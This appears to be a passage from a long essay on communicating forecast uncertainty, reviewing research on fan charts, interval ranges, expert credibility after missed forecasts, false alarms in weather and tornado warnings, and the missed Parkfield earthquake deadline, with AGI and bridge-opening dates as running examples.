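The fan chart did reasonably well in this experiment, but at the time the Bank was deciding whether to abandon it. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting after several years of large shocks. His April 2024 report recommended dropping the fan charts because, as McMahon and colleagues quote him, they "conveyed little useful information" beyond what the Bank could say more directly. He favoured more use of scenarios, which describe how the economy might develop under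 different assumptions. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of his recommendations.

Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) said in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep its fan charts "for now" and base them on past forecast errors. The committee that sets interest rates would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the shape of the fan. The two-piece normal had shown both the size of the uncertainty and the balance of risks. The new chart is easier to explain, but a reader who looks only at the chart no longer sees which way the committee thinks the forecast is likely to be wrong.

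In April 2026 the Bank went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, criticised the idea that this could become normal. Taylor (2026) argues in *Central reservations* that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone draws it. He thinks removing the chart may suggest a precision the forecast doesn't have.

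Taylor also passes on a warning from the economist Charles Goodhart that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the forecast. The Bank of England's three scenarios were labelled A, B and C. Taylor calculated that the Bank's usual method would have given a result between A and B, so anyone who took B as the central view would have been somewhat off. Readers may make the same mistake when a writer publishes an early, a middle and a late scenario for a technology. By July the Bank had a central projection again, and its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) came with a statement that the risks to inflation were "tilted to the upside".

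The experiment supports Taylor's case for the fan over a bare line. It provides much less evidence about Bernanke's actual proposal, because McMahon and colleagues have not yet reported how well people understand scenarios and did not test verbal descriptions.

### Why people like narrow ranges

A forecaster can state a range instead of using a chart, but readers may find the range useless if it is wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to choose the better of two estimates of US federal spending on education in 1987. One was $20 billion to $40 billion and the other was $18 billion to $20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, which only the wide range contained, but most people preferred the narrow one.

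Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In a simple version of their model, people prefer the estimate with the lower value of

|*t* − *m*| / *g* + α ln *g*

where *t* is the truth, *m* the middle of the range, *g* its width, and α the importance the reader attaches to precision. The wide range scores 0.375 + 3.0α and the narrow one 1.75 + 0.69α. The narrow range therefore wins for any reader whose α is above about 0.6, even though it missed.

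Readers who made the same trade-off with dates would reward overconfidence. If the bridge opens in 2033, they might think more of someone who said "2029 to 2031" than of someone who said "2027 to 2047". That preference would be reasonable in one respect, since nobody can plan a ferry business around a twenty-year window. But a forecaster who narrows her ranges to please readers will stop being calibrated, and readers who see only one of her forecasts are unlikely to notice.

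Even people who accept a range may disagree about which values within it are most likely. In three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015, *At Home on the Range?*) found that people varied greatly in how they imagined the probabilities within a numerical range. More numerate readers were more likely to picture something like a bell curve, with the middle values most likely. Adding a best estimate made that reading more common, and a simple graphic reduced the disagreement. This fits the Bank of England results, in which 40% of the public did not recognise from the range chart that values near the forecast were more likely than distant ones.

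Even readers who picture a bell curve can misjudge a forecast date, because distributions over dates are usually lopsided. The midpoint of the engineer's 80% interval is June 2031, about ten months after her median. The error is much larger with Kokotajlo's AGI forecast. The midpoint of his interval is 2038 at the earliest, so a reader who hears only the interval and takes the middle as his best guess will think he expects AGI at least eight years later than he does. A wide range therefore needs a median beside it. Giving the modal year alone would mislead readers in the other direction, by suggesting too early a date.

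### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many forecasters fear that admitting how uncertain they are will make people trust them less. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and then rated how much they trusted the number and its source.

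People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. McMahon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that communicating uncertainty can increase trust, but its main result better supports the weaker claim that a numerical range does little to reduce trust.

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues showed a national sample of Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Giving both a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists compared with a single prediction, but giving only the worst case did not. This increase disappeared when the message added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

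These results are less contradictory than they seem. The first set of experiments used statistics about the present or the recent past, and readers may expect an official unemployment figure to be exact but not a forecast of sea levels decades from now. A range can therefore make a scientist look careful when it describes the distant future, but might make a statistician look slightly less competent when it describes last month's unemployment. The kind of uncertainty also matters, because readers can use a best and a worst case, but they learn only that the expert is unsure from a vague remark that the figure might be higher or lower. If they read that a storm surge is unpredictable, they learn that the outcome could fall outside the stated limits.

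An honest forecast of a technology often contains the same admission that removed the gain in trust in Howe and colleagues' experiments. For example, the 80% interval of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts has no end this century, so they can't be expected to gain the trust that came from giving a best and worst case. The experiments on official statistics suggest that the loss might still be small if the experts state the chance of "never" as a number, but experiments on sea levels and unemployment figures can't settle that for technology forecasts. Both sets of experiments also measured readers' ratings, while the Bank of England experiment measured use of the forecast and found that the fan chart's initial disadvantage was only 0.03 percentage points.

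### How the question changes the date

Surveys of experts raise the possibility that the date a forecaster gives depends partly on how the question is asked. So far, we have assumed that forecasters already know what they think and only have to communicate it.

Since 2016, Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They give some respondents fixed probabilities and ask for the years, as in "When will there be a 50% chance that this has happened?" They give others fixed years and ask for the probabilities, as in "How likely is it that this will have happened within 20 years?"

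The bridge engineer can answer both questions from the same distribution. Her table shows that the chance reaches 50% in August 2030 and is 57% by the end of that year. But AI researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years tended to imply later arrival than those who answered the other question. Grace and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so the difference can't be explained by one group knowing more about AI. It suggests that many respondents have no finished distribution in mind and construct an answer when asked, starting from the number in the question.

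The published median doesn't show the effect of question wording. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers, then average the curves across respondents to both wordings. That is a sensible compromise, but using only one of the wordings would have produced a different date.

Describing the event differently had a far larger effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents and gave 2047 for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for every occupation. The 69-year gap is hard to justify logically, because an occupation consists largely of tasks and both questions asked what machines would be able to do, not when employers would adopt them.

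One possible reason is that respondents who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further away. The question about "every task" is more abstract, and respondents can answer it from a general impression of how fast AI is improving.

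Both dates are medians from the same survey, so a journalist can make AI seem close or distant by choosing which one to quote. Readers who saw only one date would not learn about the other from an added 80% interval, because the interval shows how uncertain people are about the question they were asked, and here the choice of question moved the median by several decades.

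## How people judge a forecast that missed

If 2029 ends and the bridge is still closed, people who heard only "2029" will think less of the engineer. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a standard for how far their opinion should fall. Experiments with forecasts of floods, eruptions and share prices suggest that people's opinions also depend on things that make no difference under the rule, such as whether the forecaster used a word or a number.

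### How much one miss should count

A miss is evidence against a forecaster only to the extent that bad forecasters miss more often than good ones. Suppose careful forecasters name the most likely year of a wide distribution and miss 85% of the time, while careless forecasters name whatever year will attract attention and miss 97% of the time. If a reader starts out thinking a forecaster is equally likely to be either kind, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of carelessness by 0.97 ÷ 0.85, or 1.14, after a miss. The probability that the forecaster is careless rises from 50% to only 53%.

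The result is very different if the forecaster said "there is a 90% chance of this by 2029". Careful forecasters miss 10% of the time when they make such claims. If careless ones miss 60% of the time, one miss multiplies the odds that the forecaster is careless by six.

| What the reader observes | Chance if the forecaster is careful | Chance if careless | Probability of "careless", starting from 50% |
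|---|---|---|---|
| One named year passes without the event | 85% | 97% | 53% |
| Ten independent named years all pass without their events | 20% | 74% | 79% |
| The event happens in the named year | 15% | 3% | 17% |
| A "90% by this date" claim fails | 10% | 60% | 86% |
| A "90% by this date" claim comes true | 90% | 40% | 31% |

One failed "90%" claim is therefore stronger evidence against a forecaster than ten missed named years. The figure of 79% also assumes that the ten misses are independent. If all ten dates depended on the same assumption, it would be closer to 53%. A single hit is much more informative than a single miss, because careless forecasters rarely name the right year.

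The 60% failure rate is invented, and real experts seem to do better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts for almost two decades, said in an interview (Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that when his experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. If careless forecasters fail 30% of the time, as those experts did, one failed claim raises the probability that the forecaster is careless to 75%.

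Readers' judgment after a miss should also depend on how careless they thought the forecaster was beforehand. A reader who initially sees only a 20% chance that the forecaster is careless should raise it to 22% after a named year turns out wrong, and to 60% after a "90%" claim fails. People who know forecasters mainly from the news may have reason to start higher. According to a summary of Tetlock's book by the investment research site CXO Advisory, the media prefer decisive, flamboyant experts to equivocal ones, even though the equivocal ones forecast better.

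### Words and numbers after a surprise

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, asked 291 people to read about an erupting volcano. Each participant read a volcanologist's forecast that gave the chance of lava travelling 3.5 km as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the information, both from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a credibility score. Participants then learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km, and they rated the expert again.

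Credibility fell in every group, least for the number alone and most for the word alone. Adding a number in brackets after "unlikely" did little to limit the loss, since that group's scores fell significantly more than the number-only group's. The order of the mixed formats also mattered. People judged the forecast more correct when the number came before the word than when they saw only the word. The format explained about 8% of the variation in lost credibility and 22% of the variation in how correct people judged the forecast to be. A repeat with 300 people gave the same pattern.

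In a second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts of a flood or a forest fire, Jenkins and colleagues added the range "10–30% likelihood". It preserved credibility as well as "20%" did, and both preserved it better than "unlikely". A third experiment, with 246 people, compared "20%" with that range and a narrower one, "15–25%", and found no reliable difference. Everyone in the third experiment saw numbers, but credibility could still fall considerably. Among less numerate participants, it fell by an average of 0.6 points after the flood and 1.1 after the fire.

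These results don't show whether people punished the expert too much, because ratings on a five-point scale can't be compared directly with Bayes' rule. Perhaps readers don't take "unlikely" and "20%" to mean the same thing, which could make it fair to judge the expert more harshly for saying "unlikely". Jenkins and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond any on the chart. Someone who takes "unlikely" to mean "this won't happen" has good reason to judge the expert more harshly when it does happen.

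The researchers prefer a different explanation, that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, while "20% likelihood" directs it to the event happening. Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested this idea and found that forecasters lose credibility when their wording directs attention to the outcome that doesn't occur. Their 2018 poster with the same title describes one such test with 436 people. When a probable flood didn't occur, an expert who had said there was a "good chance" of it lost more credibility than one who had called it "not entirely definite". Part of that gap may be deserved, because people in pilot studies took "good chance" to mean 80% and "not entirely definite" to mean 70%.

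### When a likely event fails to happen

A missed date usually resembles the flood that failed to arrive more than the lava that went too far, because the forecaster led people to expect something that hasn't happened. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested both situations in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. A financial adviser said that a share was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave a number instead (20% or 70% in the first experiment, 25% or 75% in the second). Participants imagined following the advice and learned whether they had ended up richer or poorer. They then rated how accurate the forecast was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

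| Forecast and outcome | Which wording left the adviser more credible |
|---|---|
| Low probability, and the share rose | The number |
| Low probability, and the share did not rise | The word |
| High probability, and the share rose | No reliable difference |
| High probability, and the share did not rise | No reliable difference |

So the advantage of numbers disappeared in the case most like a missed date. Jenkins and colleagues mention that an earlier experiment of theirs also found no advantage. "Likely" and "75%" both suggest that the event will happen, so people are equally disappointed when it doesn't. The outcome affected credibility much more than the wording did. On a score built from eleven-point scales, average credibility was 7.0 after accurate forecasts and 3.9 after inaccurate ones in the first experiment, and 5.5 and 2.6 in the second.

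The second row of the table may matter for people who announce a modal year. If 2028 passes without AGI, the outcome Kokotajlo considered more likely will have happened. But "a 27% chance by the end of 2028" draws attention to AGI arriving, so he may get less credit than someone who said "AGI is unlikely by the end of 2028" and meant the same probability. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment in which people read forecasts about imaginary shares and learned the result a minute later.

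Collins and Mandel argue that people judge a forecast as advice. On this view, an adviser who says a share is unlikely to rise has told people not to buy it, and they judge whether that was good advice. In the second experiment, participants found advisers more credible when the implied advice matched the outcome. Once the researchers had accounted for that match, the size of the probability error did not help explain credibility. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the only numerical forecasts were 25% and 75%. The error was therefore always 0.25 for an adviser on the right side of 50% and 0.75 for one on the wrong side, so the experiment could not test whether people judge a failed 60% forecast less harshly than a failed 90% one.

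The experiment is also evidence against the idea that people hear "unlikely" as "impossible". Participants translated "unlikely" as a 48% chance on average, which is so high that some of them probably misread the question.

After a forecast missed, people rated the expert as less credible but were more willing to take precautions when they heard the same forecast again. In one experiment, after the lava had flowed farther than the forecast suggested, Jenkins and colleagues repeated the forecast, set two years later, and asked whether to evacuate the city. The average answer moved from 2.67 to 2.06 on a scale where 1 meant "definitely evacuate today". In the other two experiments, people were willing to pay about £85 to £190 more to insure their belongings, depending on the group. The forecast's format made no overall difference to these decisions. People may have learned that the danger was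 real, so we can't tell from their choices how much they still relied on the expert.

### The edge of the interval

A forecaster who gives an interval is judged differently. In *The boundary effect* (2018), Teigen, Løhre and Hohle told 248 people about two geologists who had forecast how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance that it would reach between 4 and 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance of between 2 and 9 km. Both forecasts could have come from the same distribution, because a 90% interval has to be wider than a 50% one. Each group was told that the flood had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, which was always outside the narrow interval but within the wide one or at its edge.

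On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right), the geologist with the wide interval scored 6.06 and the one with the narrow interval 3.17. Most people had noticed the probabilities, since 87% said the geologist with the wide interval was more certain. They still treated the ends of a 50% interval as limits, although half of all outcomes should fall outside them.

The bridge engineer's forecast could produce the same contrast. Her 80% interval ends in August 2034, but a 50% interval from the same table would run only from about the end of March 2029 to the middle of 2032. If the bridge opens in May 2033, readers will probably say she was right if they saw the 80% interval and wrong if they saw the 50% interval.

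In another experiment by Teigen and colleagues, 170 Norwegian students read one of two flood forecasts. One was 2 to 8 km with 5 km most likely, and the other was 5 to 7 km with 6 km most likely. The flood reached 8 km. Students considered the wide forecast, which included that distance, more correct even though its central estimate was further from the truth. The difference was larger among students with better numerical skills, so the effect doesn't seem to come from poor arithmetic.

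Ratings fell more gradually with the size of the error when a forecast had no interval. Another 180 students compared a hydrologist who said that a lake would most likely rise by 40 cm with one who said 20 to 60 cm. The first hydrologist's rating dropped steadily as the actual rise went from 40 to 70 cm. The second's stayed about the same at 40, 50 and 60 cm, then dropped at 70. Ratings of expertise and future trust followed the same pattern. Averaged over the four outcomes, students trusted neither hydrologist more than the other.

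Yaniv and Foster found that people prefer a narrow estimate that just misses to a wide one that contains the truth. This is compatible with the results of Teigen and colleagues, who asked which estimate was correct rather than which one people preferred, because someone can call a wide interval correct and still find it useless. A forecaster who gives a narrow interval tends to look more expert before the outcome is known (in the first boundary experiment, 87% of people thought the narrow forecaster used more advanced models), but one who gives a wide interval is more likely to look right afterwards.

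The boundary effect did not appear with one wording. When a hydrologist said that the lake "can" rise by 60 cm, students still thought the statement fairly accurate after a rise of 70 cm. A forecast such as "The bridge could open as early as 2028" should be similarly hard to call wrong, but it gives no probability, so nobody can include it in a test of calibration.

### What is special about dates

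Forecasts of dates differ from forecasts of floods and share prices in several ways that affect how harshly people judge a miss. One is that readers may hear a named year as a deadline, as Ord suspects. When the engineer says "2029 is the most likely year", they may hear "it will be open by the end of 2029". If they treat this as something like a 90% promise, they would be right to move from 50% to 86% after a miss, but her actual statement justifies a much smaller change.

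People also learn about a late miss before they know how large it is. When a flood stops at 8 km, they can see at once how far off the forecast was, but when 2029 ends, they know only that the bridge isn't open yet. According to the engineer's table, the bridge opens by the end of 2031 in half of the cases where it is still closed at that point, and most people would call that a near miss. In another 13%, it opens after 2034 or never. A newspaper that reviews her forecast in January 2030 has to judge it without knowing which of these will happen, and readers may not return to the question when the bridge opens.

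Forecasts that are too early are also proven wrong sooner than forecasts that are too late. In January 2030, everyone can see that the engineer's forecast of 2029 was too early. A colleague who named 2045 may be much further from the truth, but nobody can show that until the bridge opens. Until an event happens, only the early forecasts can have been proven wrong, so the people who made them may look worse as a group than they deserve.

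People may also disagree about whether the event has happened at all. Without resolution criteria, the engineer and her critics could both claim to be right after a partial opening of the bridge, and AGI may arrive even more gradually. In Forethought, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but as they climb, the haze thickens so slowly that they can't say when they entered the cloud. He mentions an early 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the best existing AI systems already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but accepts that the matter is debatable. People who named 2026 for AGI could therefore claim success while their critics recorded a failure, and both could cite serious sources.

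### "Right, but early"

Forecasters judge their own misses too, and Tetlock studied how they do it. Jason Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes how each expert in the project divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. For some questions, Tetlock also asked beforehand how likely each outcome would be if the expert's own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' rule to work out from the experts' earlier answers how far they should change their minds, and compare that with how far they did.

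Experts who had been wrong often changed their minds too little. CXO Advisory's summary lists some of their defences: the timing was off, it was a close call, or they had been unlucky. An expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could say that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Tetlock found that experts who relied heavily on such defences kept most of their confidence, while those who didn't use them became less sure of their views.

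Each of these defences is sometimes valid. Unlikely things do happen, and the engineer would be unlucky if the bridge opened in 2036. But an expert who excuses her missed forecasts by saying they nearly came true should also admit which of her correct forecasts were nearly wrong.

The most important defence of a missed date is that the forecast was "right, but early". It is legitimate when the forecaster published the possibility of delay in advance. If the bridge opens in 2031, the engineer can point to her table, which allowed for the delay. Someone who was almost certain of 2029 can't dismiss the delay as a detail, because he had given it almost no chance.

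How people judge a missed forecast also depends on what the disagreement was about. If the engineer's main opponent had said that the city would never finish the bridge, an opening in 2033 would largely vindicate her, because they disagreed about whether it would happen. If he had said 2034, they disagreed about when, and he was closer. The Parkfield earthquake did eventually come, in 2004, but that did little to support the forecasters' particular model of the fault, because almost anyone who knew the fault's history expected another earthquake there at some point.

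The reasons for a delay can help to separate a sound forecast from a lucky one. The engineer may have written that the bridge would open about two years after the main span was in place. If the span was late but the last two years went as she described, she probably understood the project and misjudged one stage. If none of the steps she described took place and the bridge opened because the government changed the design, she has a weaker case for saying that she was merely early. Even a fair explanation may not comfort people who acted on the date. A ferry owner who sold his boats at the end of 2029 loses more than three years of fares if the bridge opens in 2033.

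The plea also needs a time limit, because a forecaster can otherwise repeat it for ever. The engineer's table sets that limit at the end of 2034. If the bridge is still closed then, the outcome is the one she called "later or never" and gave an 8% chance. A sceptic who gave it a 50% chance would have assigned it about six times the probability she did. That evidence for the sceptic's forecast over hers is as strong as the evidence from a failed "90% by this date", and she can no longer explain the miss by saying that 2029 was only the most likely year.

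## Trust after repeated and public misses

Participants in those experiments judged one forecast and one outcome. Most of the evidence on how trust changes as misses accumulate comes from weather forecasting, because the same audience sees forecasters make frequent errors.

### A winter of bad forecasts

The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc studied repeated errors with a computer game, described in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) and more fully in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014). In the game, 304 students managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000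 penalty, so salting was the better choice whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. They learned the actual temperature after each decision and could win a few real dollars for playing well.

Some players saw only a forecast temperature, such as 35°F. Two other groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature with a recommendation on whether to salt. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 3.3°F in one half of the game and 6.5°F in the other. Players rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 5.

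Trust fell when the forecast errors doubled. Among players who had the accurate half first, those who saw a chance of freezing rated their trust higher over the whole game (2.6 when the chance was a percentage and 2.8 when it was days out of 100) than those who saw only a number (2.1). Probabilities raised trust throughout, but they did not reliably change how much trust players lost as the forecasts got worse.

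Probability forecasts did more for players' decisions. LeClerc calculated how much money each player's choices would lose on average, compared with the best possible choices. When the errors doubled, this loss grew by $382 a day for players who saw only a number, $264 for those who saw percentages and $231 for those who saw days out of 100. Part of the reason is that only the players who saw probabilities could tell that the chance of freezing was generally higher in the inaccurate half. On a set of days when salting was the right choice in both halves, these players salted more often in the inaccurate half (72% of the time, up from 64%), while the other players salted less often (58%, down from 63%).

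The order of the two halves also mattered. Players who started with the inaccurate forecasts rated their trust in them at 2.0 on average, and in the accurate ones that followed at 2.4. Players who saw the same accurate forecasts first rated them at 2.9. Sixty days of better forecasts therefore closed about 40% of the gap, so LeClerc's conclusion that trust could not be regained once it was lost is too strong. Some of the remaining gap may be unrelated to the early errors, because these players reached the accurate forecasts late in a long game, when many players had run out of virtual money. Among players who began with the inaccurate half, those who saw probabilities no longer had a reliable advantage in either trust or decisions, which should worry anyone about to publish a first forecast.

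### Crying wolf in the laboratory

A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that doesn't happen. Many forecasters fear the *cry wolf effect*, in which people who have heard too many false alarms ignore the next warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. They gave players of a shorter version of the game a computer adviser that recommended salting when the chance of freezing passed a set threshold. Lower thresholds produced more false alarms. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the game's 60 days.

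The table uses figures from LeClerc, who analysed 354 players. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6. Compliance compares players' choices with those of people who had no adviser, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

| Adviser recommends salt when the chance of freezing reaches | False alarms, as a share of salt recommendations | Freezing nights without a recommendation | Trust: advice only | Trust: advice and probability | Compliance: advice only | Compliance: advice and probability |
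|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Trust tended to rise as false alarms became rarer, but compliance rose and then fell, which trust ratings alone would not have shown. The adviser that gave the fewest false alarms also failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and players used its advice no more than they would have by chance.

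Raising the threshold from 20%, which was best for saving money, to 30% had no reliable effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Keeping it at 20% and showing the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions. It also seemed to raise trust, though that result could be due to chance. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers considered their results the first controlled evidence of a cry wolf effect in weather decisions and called the effect moderate.

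The game may understate the effect because its false-alarm rates varied little. Even in the group with the fewest false alarms, most recommendations to salt were wrong, so nobody could compare a reliable adviser with an unreliable one. Heeding a false alarm also always cost $1,000, whereas many real-life warnings are less expensive to heed.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings issued in the United States are not followed by a tornado. This share, called the *false-alarm ratio*, varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to look for a cry wolf effect in casualty records from 1986 onwards. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher ratio, after allowing for how strong the tornadoes were, how often they struck and how much notice people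 had.

Deaths are the most important outcome, but they measure trust only indirectly. The economists did not know who had heard a warning or taken shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Researchers who questioned residents could measure behaviour more directly.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that both false alarms and tornadoes that struck without a warning reduced trust in the National Weather Service, which issues tornado warnings. People with less trust were less inclined to act on a future warning. The study measured trust as a rating and recorded only how people intended to respond.

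Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, studied what people actually did by telephoning 804 residents within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet a county's ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between residents. Even without that adjustment, the correlation between the actual ratio and residents' perceptions was only 0.075, where 1 would be a perfect match.

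For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States online. On average, people thought that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the true average for their counties was about 87%. Their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual false-alarm ratios, and the actual ratios did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Among otherwise similar people, an estimate 20 percentage points higher was associated with about 17% higher odds of saying so.

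### Why the tornado studies disagree

The result from Lim and colleagues may not show that false alarms make people more careful, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, because cause and effect could run the other way. The survey asked people what they had done in the past and what they thought of warnings now. People who repeatedly took shelter from tornadoes that never came have good reason to remember the false alarms. Those who ignored every siren may never have noticed whether a tornado followed. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

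Their finding that the actual ratio made no difference is also weaker than it looks. In about 30% of cases, the respondent's county had had no correct tornado warnings in five years, and most of the other ratios were high too. With so little variation, even a sizeable effect would be hard to detect. Trainor and colleagues surveyed people in counties across the country, whose memories were fresher, but only 11% of the households they tried responded. Of the people they reached, 31% were over 65, compared with 13% of the residents of those counties.

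People also mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, because the evidence was mistaken or someone was lying, and these people tended to think false alarms were more common. If a tornado crosses the far side of the county, the Weather Service counts the warning as a success, but a resident who saw only rain may count it as a failure. Officials issue no notice afterwards to explain that a warning was false, or why. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends being open about this to reduce scepticism and build trust.

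Sheltering from a tornado usually takes only a few minutes, which may explain why many people forgive false warnings. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, relief and gratitude rose sharply after a false alarm, while anger did not change. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said it would make them more critical, so some must have said both. Evacuating is far more disruptive, but LeClerc mentions research on hurricanes in which most people who had left home unnecessarily said they would leave again.

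Overall, the evidence suggests that frequent false alarms do some damage, but that it is smaller and less consistent than the fable implies. I would give the most weight to the casualty records and the telephone survey, because they measured deaths and recent behaviour, and both point towards a real effect. If the effect is real, it doesn't seem to depend on people accurately counting a forecaster's errors.

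Forecasters can reduce false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but they then miss more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters raised their threshold for tornado warnings without becoming more skilful. They issued fewer false alarms, missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. The bridge engineer faces a similar choice. She could name 2034 instead of 2029 and probably disappoint no one, but the ferry owner would then have no warning of the earlier, more likely dates.

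### Contradicted claims about COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists and governments had to make public statements that new evidence might soon contradict. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments, with more than 6,000 Americans, on how such statements affect trust. Playing down the uncertainty in epidemic projections could increase support for the science in the short term, but learning that a projection had been reversed could weaken that gain or even reduce trust. Politicians were arguing about the same projections at the time, so the effects may differ in size for a less divisive subject.

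Batteux and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a contradicted claim more directly in a randomised trial, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They showed 328 British adults a government representative's announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, in either a certain version or one that included uncertainty. Everyone then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated both fell further among people who had seen the certain version. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but large enough to matter in a national campaign.

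Admitting uncertainty therefore protected trust in this trial, whereas giving probabilities in the salting game did not clearly reduce the loss of trust, possibly because people already know weather forecasts are uncertain. When LeClerc asked players how they had decided, the most common temperature limit they gave for salting was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, so they were allowing for error that nobody had mentioned. People have no such experience with new vaccines and may simply believe a confident statement. Forecasts of a new technology are similar to the vaccine announcement, since few readers know how far off such dates usually are.

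Neither pandemic study involved a predicted date that passed. Participants learned of the contradiction within minutes of the original claim. It came from another statement, which they could choose to doubt, whereas nobody can doubt that a year such as 2029 has ended.

### Parkfield after the deadline

The Parkfield earthquake forecast is closer to a forecast of a technology date, because it concerned one event, years ahead, with a published deadline. It also had unusually strong official backing, including an endorsement from the national council that evaluates earthquake predictions. Scientists had surrounded the village with instruments to record the earthquake and any warning signs.

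In October 1992, two months before the deadline, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck the Parkfield area. Following a plan agreed in advance, the USGS announced at least a 37% chance that the expected magnitude 6 earthquake would occur within 72 hours. Reporters hurried to Parkfield, but the larger earthquake did not follow. By January 1993, the forecast had produced both a short-term false alarm and a missed deadline.

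The official review that found the flaw in the method still recommended that monitoring continue, which was reasonable. The scientists had been far too sure about the date, but Parkfield remained one of the most likely places in California for a moderate earthquake, and the instruments would be just as useful whenever it came.

The instruments were in place when the earthquake struck on September 28, 2004. Bakun and colleagues (2005) reported in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that it gave scientists their first dense set of measurements from so close to a large earthquake. The instruments had picked up no obvious signs beforehand, and the researchers concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible. Bakun had been one of the two lead scientists behind the 1985 forecast, which had publicly missed its date.

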